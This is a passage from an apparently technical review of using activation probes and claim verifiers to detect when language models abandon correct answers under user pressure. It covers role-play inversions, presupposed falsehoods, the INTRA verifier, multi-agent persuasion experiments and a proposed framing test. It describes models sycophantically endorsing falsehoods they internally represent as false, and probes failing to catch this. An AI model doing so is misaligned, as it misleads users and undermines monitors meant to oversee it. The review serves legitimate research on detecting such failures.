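| Chakras | Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Inverts |

The probe's readings inverted on the same questions as the model's answers, so the probe would have recovered few, if any, of the correct verdicts the model had stopped giving. An operator who tested the probe on a few general facts during the conversation would have found nothing wrong. Training on "opposite day" had taught the probe to handle one kind of mismatch between the truth and the model's answer, but this didn't generalize to another kind. A probe trained on answers that flipped under "I believe" prompts could have the same weakness.

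The chakras conversation is the better test because the correct answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. The shift in that conversation is hard to call a response to evidence, since a transcript in which the model appears to have praised chakras is not evidence about whether chakras exist.

Further experiments suggest that the model is role-playing. When two characters argued over whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the speaker. If the model were accumulating evidence instead, the effect would build up regardless of whose turn it was. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at a user's request had much weaker effects than the conversations. After a user told the model that it was being evaluated and the model criticised its own replies, the chakras readings moved back towards the facts, but the margin stayed below zero.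 Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations fit the role the model is playing at the time, and that its knowledge has not changed in a more lasting way.

A user who states a false belief may also be prompting the model to play the role of someone who agrees. This could explain why factual probes transfer poorly to sycophantic replies, though nobody has tested the connection directly.

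The inversion appeared from about layers 24 to 26, where facts first become readable in Gemma, and persisted in later layers. It also appeared in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma but hardly at all in the 4-billion-parameter one. This does not necessarily contradict Bao and colleagues' finding that truth directions are more consistent in more capable models, because they varied grammar and worked examples and gave the model no role to play. Lampinen and colleagues used only a handful of conversations, and nearly all the evidence comes from Gemma. They could repeat only the opposite-day test in Qwen3-14B, because that model answered just 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with.

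### Falsehoods taken for granted

Users often don't state their false beliefs. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) presented 25 falsehoods in Italian, each in five ways, to Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They counted an error when the reply followed the falsehood instead of naming the correct person, place or thing. They then checked whether the correct word could still be read from the activations.

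| How the prompt conveys the falsehood | Errors out of 25 | Errors with the correct word readable |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposes it | 18 | 18 |
| Appeals to consensus | 4 | 2 |
| Cites an invented source | 3 | 1 |
| States it as a premise | 3 | 3 |
| Asks a leading question | 1 | 1 |

The difference between presupposition and the other four framings is too large to be chance, even with 25 facts, but its cause is less clear. Davide and Collovà say in places that only the wording of the falsehood varies and the question stays the same, but in their list of prompts the question changes too. In 19 of the 25 presupposing prompts, the question is about something other than the disputed fact, such as the number of inhabitants of "London, capital of France". Only six have a question about the fact itself, for example who painted "Caravaggio's Mona Lisa". In the other four framings, the falsehood is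 followed by a request for the truth.

The model may therefore have made more errors because the falsehood was presupposed, or because nobody asked about it. One prompt is a request for the length of the Po, "the river that crosses Verona". A reply that gives the correct length without mentioning that Verona is on the Adige answers the question but fails to volunteer a correction, which is different from a flip. However, Kim and colleagues found that naming a wrong option inside the question hurt accuracy more than a separate misleading premise did, so the presupposition itself may still have contributed.

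Davide and Collovà read the activations with a Jacobian lens. It resembles the logit lens, but first transforms each activation by an estimate of how the remaining layers would change it. They called the correct word readable if it ranked among the top ten of about 51,000 tokens in layers 19 to 29. The correct word was readable in 25 of the 29 errors with the Jacobian lens, compared with 21 with the logit lens.

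That is weaker evidence of suppressed knowledge than it sounds, because the words "capital of France" could bring up "Paris" by association, whether or not the model represents the claim about London as false. A comparison with related but wrong names, such as Lyon, would help, and so would a false alarm rate, which the study doesn't give for either lens. It does give one for a linear probe trained to detect false premises. The probe was trained on 640 prompts about other facts in the same five framings. At its best layer, it caught 18 of the 29 errors and wrongly flagged 4 of 20 prompts with true premises.

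An intervention gives better evidence that the correct answer was available, at least in some cases. For the 25 errors with a readable correct word, the researchers removed the direction of the false word ("London", say) from the activations while the model wrote its reply. Two human annotators, who didn't know which condition each reply came from, judged that this corrected 11 of the 25 and made 3 worse. Removing a random direction corrected none, and removing the linear probe's direction didn't restore the correct word in any reply. A verifier can't use this method as it stands, because someone must first identify the false word.

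## Probe-based claim verifiers and how to test them under framing

Claim verifiers usually check each claim apart from the text or conversation it came from. A common design splits a text into short factual statements, searches for documents about each one and has a language model judge whether the documents support it. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the search and tests how well models can check claims using only what they learned in training.

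A verifier for this task receives the text of a claim and estimates the probability that it is true. It may not use documents, the question that led to the claim, or any surrounding text, so the task excludes a user's opinion by definition. The benchmark instead covers little-known subjects, claims by people and by models, 25 languages, claims extracted from long answers, and claims written by a different model from the one that checks them.

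A limited search found no study that tests a probe-based verifier on neutral and opinion-framed versions of the same claims. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* is the nearest match. It takes 71,708 pairs of true and false statements from its truth dataset and has users assert them in ten formats, from a hesitant guess to an appeal to authority. But it trains separate probes on the original statements and the users' versions, and its assistant always agrees with the user, so the data contain no flips. Applying the truth probe unchanged to the users' versions would be a useful first experiment.

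### How INTRA scores a claim

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods, including their own verifier, INTRA (Intrinsic Truthfulness Assessment), on the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Phi-4-mini. INTRA presents each claim as if the model had written it in reply to the fixed request "Generate true statement", and computes a score in four steps.

1. At each layer, it takes a weighted average of the activations at all the claim's tokens. A learned vector θ determines the weights.
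2. A linear probe turns each layer's average into a probability that the claim is true.
3. Quantile normalisation puts the probabilities from different layers on a common scale.
4. A regression adds up the rescaled values, with a learned weight for each layer.

In symbols, for a claim whose token i has activation **h**ₗ,ᵢ at layer l,

αₗ,ᵢ = exp(θ · **h**ₗ,ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(θ · **h**ₗ,ₖ)

pₗ = σ(**W** · Σᵢ αₗ,ᵢ **h**ₗ,ᵢ)

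score = Σₗ βₗ q(pₗ) + b

where q is the quantile normalisation. Suppose the probabilities at one layer all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, while those at another run from 0.05 to 0.95. A value of 0.58 may be among the highest at the first layer but unremarkable at the second. The normalisation compares each value with others from the same layer, so the regression can treat it as high in one case and ordinary in the other.

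INTRA uses only the middle third of the layers, 11 to 22 in Llama. This gave an average AUROC of 0.777 over the nine datasets, compared with 0.744 for layer 16 alone, 0.653 for the first layers and 0.680 for the last. Combining layers also avoids the need to choose one, which matters because the best layer differed between datasets.

All the training claims come from one dataset of simple questions about people, places and works. Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions and a larger model turned each answer into a statement, so the false claims are Llama's own mistakes. This partly avoids the aliasing in studies that keep only questions the model gets right, because Llama gave all of these answers, both correct and incorrect. But a probe could still fit many of the labels by detecting how unsure the model is or how obscure the subject is. Obscurity can't be the whole explanation, since INTRA also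 did better than the other methods within groups of equally popular subjects.

### How much better than asking

The table gives average AUROCs over the nine datasets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| Spoken verdict | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| Probability of the claim's text | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.664 | 0.688 |
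| Direction from averages | 0.714 | 0.587 | 0.733 | 0.678 |
| Spoken verdict with web search | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.775 |

INTRA clearly beats the methods based on output probabilities, the best of which uses the probability of the claim's text. It beats simply asking the model by 1.3 points on average, and by less than a point in two of the three models. In Phi-4-mini, Marks and Tegmark's simple method, which uses a direction computed from averages, beats both INTRA and asking the model.

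INTRA's small lead partly reflects its training data. One of the nine datasets contains the same kind of claims that INTRA was trained on, and on that dataset INTRA scores 0.893 in Llama, compared with 0.728 for the spoken verdict. On the other eight, INTRA averages 0.762 and the spoken verdict 0.749. The spoken verdict may also be at a disadvantage because the model had to answer only TRUE or FALSE after a short explanation. If that word alone determined the score, many pairs of true and false claims tied. Using the probability of "TRUE" instead would give a finer ranking and probably a higher AUROC.

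The two datasets closest to real use contain claims that professional fact-checkers or trained annotators had examined. INTRA does much worse on them than on template sentences about cities (0.990) or companies (0.930). On 349 English claims from AVeriTeC, it scores 0.667 in Llama, about the same as the probability of the text (0.674). On the multilingual X-Fact, it scores 0.571. Web search raises the score of the model's stated verdict to 0.744 and 0.733 on the two datasets, though some of the searches may have found the published fact-checks themselves. GPT-4.1 without search averaged 0.840 over all nine datasets. Like Azaria and Mitchell's early comparison with GPT-4, this suggests that operators who only want a claim checked would often do better asking a stronger model.

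### Where the opinion comes in the prompt

All the models in these experiments are decoder-only, so later tokens can't change the activations of earlier ones. An opinion that comes after the token where the probe reads therefore can't affect the probe's output.

| Position of the opinion | Reading at the end of the claim | Reading just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before the claim | Can change | Can change |
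| After the claim | Can't change | Can change |

When the opinion follows the claim and the probe reads at the end of the claim, the opinion cannot affect the score, so the probe makes the same errors it would make on the claim alone. In the earlier example of 200 flips, if the probe is 72% accurate on the neutral versions of those claims, its flip recovery is exactly 72%, however forcefully the user insists. This figure is the probe's neutral accuracy measured again, and is not evidence of resistance to sycophancy.

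The guarantee holds only if everything before the claim is identical, including the system prompt, and the claim splits into the same tokens in both prompts. The tokens can differ at the boundary if, say, the tokenizer merges a full stop with the quotation mark that follows it. Even when both conditions are met, small rounding differences can remain. The argument doesn't apply to models that process text in both directions, because later words can change the activations of earlier ones.

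In a conversation, the guarantee covers only the few claims made before the user first gives an opinion. The chakras conversation is an extreme case, with a whole transcript preceding each question. An operator can restore the guarantee by copying the claim into a fresh prompt, as INTRA does. This takes one extra pass through the model, about 56 milliseconds in Vazhentsev and colleagues' measurements. Reading a probe inside the conversation avoids that pass because the model has already computed the activations, but the time saved has to outweigh the risk that the conversation distorts the reading.

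Copying works only for claims that make sense alone. Vazhentsev and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to discard claims such as "He rose to international fame", whose subject is unclear without context. This filter removed 21% of all claims and 55% of those in one set extracted from long answers. A working verifier can't discard so many claims, so it would need a model to rewrite them with the missing names filled in. That model takes the conversation as input, so the user's slant could enter the rewritten claims. Copying would also preserve a presupposition such as "London, capital of France", because it is part of the claim's wording.

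### Asking the same model again

An operator who can copy a claim into a fresh prompt for a probe can also use that prompt to ask the model whether the claim is true. This neutral question needs no labelled data and works with closed models. In the INTRA comparison, it took about 250 milliseconds, four to five times as long as the probe, because the model wrote an explanation before answering. Reading the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next token takes only one pass, which removes most of the probe's speed advantage.

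To be neutral, the question has to be asked without the conversation in the prompt. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the conversation stays in. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them, the attackers, argued for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the other agents the question in a separate call, with the last five rounds of discussion in the prompt. The group never saw the answers. The researchers call this a private probe, but it is a question to the model and doesn't involve activations.

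With three attackers, the other agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns, but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. Asking the agents in private therefore revealed more errors than their public statements did. When an agent's private answer was false, its public statement ignored the false claim or hedged 58% of the time.

The original instruction told agents to use both their knowledge and the discussion, which might have led them to report what the group thought. Huang and colleagues checked this by asking agents again, this time for the answer they themselves believed, and telling them they could disagree. Agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the true one in 9.1% of cases. Hiding which messages the agents had written made no difference, so a tendency to stay consistent with their own earlier statements doesn't explain the result either.

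Before any discussion, models gave the false answer to the same question only 0.2% of the time. Discussion doesn't change a model's weights, so a fresh call without the transcript should return to about that rate. The rate is low partly because the researchers had excluded questions on which a screening model tended to give the false answer. The other answers were not necessarily correct. On one dataset, the two best-informed models knew 85% of the facts beforehand. After discussion with three attackers, one model ended with the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known, and the other on 80%. A high score on neutral questions is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will answer when the discussion is in its context.

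In a smaller comparison, closer to a chatbot facing one stubborn user, a single agent talked only to a single attacker and ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time. Language models labelled all these answers, but a second model from a different company agreed with 87.5% of the labels it checked. Huang and colleagues didn't read activations, so the study doesn't show whether a probe would have found the true answer when the agent gave the false one in private.

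### A test that separates the explanations

The following test would show whether a probe adds anything beyond asking the model the neutral question. It needs an open-weight model, a few thousand claims with reliable labels, and ordinary computing resources.

Every claim appears with a user who endorses it, one who denies it and one who does neither, and the extra sentence comes either before or after the claim. With "[claim]" standing for a true statement such as "Toronto is in Canada" or a false one such as "Chicago is in Canada", the prompts look like this:

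| User's stance | Extra sentence first | Claim first |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | "I'm sure the next statement is true. [claim]" | "[claim] I'm sure that statement is true." |
| Denies | "I'm sure the next statement is false. [claim]" | "[claim] I'm sure that statement is false." |
| Neither | "The next statement is about a city. [claim]" | "[claim] That statement is about a city." |

Each prompt ends by asking, in the same words, whether the statement is true or false. The researcher also runs a neutral version of every claim, with no extra sentence, and reads the probe at the end of the claim and just before the reply. When the claim comes before the extra sentence, the reading at the end of the claim must match the neutral one apart from rounding. Any larger difference points to an error in the code.

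The test needs prompts with a neutral filler because irrelevant text can shift a probe's reading as much as relevant text does. A stricter filler names the claim without endorsing it, like the control sentences in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, which only point out that a certain option is on the list. Tests in which users state the whole claim before it appears again should include this stricter filler, since repetition could also affect the activations.

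A test should use more than one wording of the user's opinion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared 21 ways of expressing an opinion on 42,000 factual questions in 14 models. The most influential factors were how confidently the user stated the opinion, whose opinion it was, and whether the user presented it as shared with the model. The user's own expertise mattered little, which agrees with the finding that experts sway models more when someone else cites them than when they speak for themselves. A reasonable selection would include a hesitant user, a confident one, a quoted professor and a sentence such as "We both know that this is true." *Locating Sycophancy* adds two useful variants, a user who admits to being nearly always wrong and an expert who only hopes that an answer is right. Neither gives much reason to believe the claim,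 so a large shift in the probe's reading would be hard to defend as a response to evidence.

The researcher trains the probe on neutral prompts and fixes its weights, layer, token and threshold before running any framed prompt. For comparison, the researcher also trains a second probe on framed prompts, with the user's view balanced across true and false claims and the truth as the label. The test claims should cover relations absent from both training sets, such as employers and burial places if the training claims concern birthplaces and languages. The test opinions should use wordings absent from the second probe's training prompts.

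A baseline classifier that sees only the words of the claim shows how much of the probe's success could come from the text. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the two statements in each pair differ only in the answer, but a text classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names. One pair gives Genichi Kawakami's given name as "Angelo" in one statement and "Gen'ichi" in the other, so the spelling alone reveals the answer. Duszenko found that sycophancy probes had a clear advantage over word frequencies in one model and none in another, so researchers need to repeat this check for each model.

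The neutral question is the other essential baseline. A flip is by definition a claim that the model judged correctly when asked neutrally, so the neutral question scores 100% on flips and no probe can beat it there. To avoid this, a test should use one neutral wording to select the flips and a different one as the baseline. It should also compare the probe with the neutral question on all the claims, including those that the model misjudges without any opinion, because those are the claims on which a probe could improve on the neutral question.

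Flips can occur only when the user is wrong, either by endorsing a false claim or by denying a true one. A bias towards "false" or towards contradicting the user can inflate a probe's flip recovery, so researchers should report flip recovery separately for each kind of flip, along with the probe's accuracy when the user is right and when the model resists a mistaken user.

It also helps to report how far each opinion moves the score of the same claim:

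shift = **w** · (**h**_framed − **h**_neutral)

This is a change in log-odds, and the offset b cancels out. Suppose that true claims average +2 and false ones −2 on neutral prompts, and that an endorsement adds 3 to both. False claims now average +1, so a threshold at zero accepts most of them, even though the probe still ranks true claims above false ones as well as before. This uniform shift would leave the AUROC unchanged among endorsed claims but lower it once endorsed and denied claims are pooled. If the shift differs between true and false claims, the opinion has changed the separation between them.

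The table shows some possible results for flips, with invented figures.

| Frozen probe, framed prompts | Frozen probe, neutral versions | Balanced probe, framed prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 93% | The reading survives the opinion |
| 30% | 92% | 90% | The information is present, but the frozen probe misses it |
| 30% | 92% | 52% | Neither probe finds the answer at this token |
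| 60% | 62% | 65% | The probe is weak even without an opinion |

The number of flips determines how precise the result is. With 200 flips and a recovery of 70%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. Getting 200 flips takes about 450 prompts with mistaken users if the model flips on 44% of them, and about 2,350 if it flips on 8.5%. Since models differ this much, a researcher should measure the flip rate on a small sample before deciding how many claims to collect.

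### Access, refitting and calibration

A probe needs the model's activations, which only the company running a closed model can obtain. Everyone else can use an open model to check claims from any source, as Vazhentsev and colleagues did with claims written by other models. But this verifier is limited to the open model's knowledge, and it can't show whether the closed model represents its own answer as false.

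Each new model also needs a new probe, because its activations may have a different length or use different directions. Light retraining may leave an old probe usable, as it did in Pandey's experiment with training against sycophancy, but an operator can't assume this without testing. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* estimates how many labels a new probe takes. For a probe that reads all layers, trained on D labelled examples from a model with N billion parameters, the error is

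E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

where the error is 1 − AUROC and E(N) is the lowest error that model can reach. For true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, B is 3,400 and E(N) is 0.15 · N^(−0.22). With 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.14, or an AUROC of 0.86. With 1,000 labels the AUROC is only about 0.68, although a simpler probe that reads one token does better when labels are few. These estimates describe plain statements and mostly models without assistant training. An operator would still have to repeat the framing test after each update.

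A verifier can rank claims well even if its scores can't be trusted as probabilities. Vazhentsev and colleagues evaluate INTRA with metrics that depend only on the ranking, and the regression that produces its final score can give values below 0 or above 1. How often a flag is correct also depends on how common false claims are. Suppose a probe catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. If half of all claims are false, 80% of the flagged claims are false. If only one in ten is false, 1,000 claims produce 80 correct flags and 180 wrong ones, so 31% of the flagged claims are false. An operator therefore has to set the threshold using claims like those the verifier will receive, both with and without user opinions.

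### Claims that the model can't know

Events after training are the clearest example of facts that a probe can't supply. If a company has since changed its chief executive, a good probe may classify a claim naming the old one as true with high confidence, because that is what the model learned. Asking the model a neutral question fails in the same way. Both methods need a rule that sends claims about recent or changeable facts to a search.

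*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid et al., 2026) builds such a routing system from output probabilities and written explanations instead of probes. It measures certainty mainly as the difference between the probabilities of "true" and "false". For consistency, the model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and a second model scores how much the explanations contradict each other. For example, given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that knows the capital is Canberra should mention Canberra in both explanations.

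If certainty and consistency are both high, the system answers without a search. If both are low, it runs a long search in several rounds. If only one is high, it searches for the specific point in doubt. With GPT-4o on HoVER, a set of claims that require several facts, the system reached an F1 score of 0.76 for false claims, compared with 0.68 for the best of four earlier systems. (F1 combines the share of false claims that a system finds with the share of its "false" verdicts that are right.) The combined signal was also better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. On scientific claims with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 23.5 to 12.9 percentage points.

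The consistency measure works as a small framing test. If a model accepts whichever assumption it is given, it will contradict itself, and the system then consults a source. Wang, Khalid and colleagues didn't test the measure with user opinions, and a model that is firmly wrong would pass both checks. A probe score could be a third signal in such a system, but only for deciding whether to search. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that once the retrieved documents are in the prompt, a high score may mean only that they support the claim.
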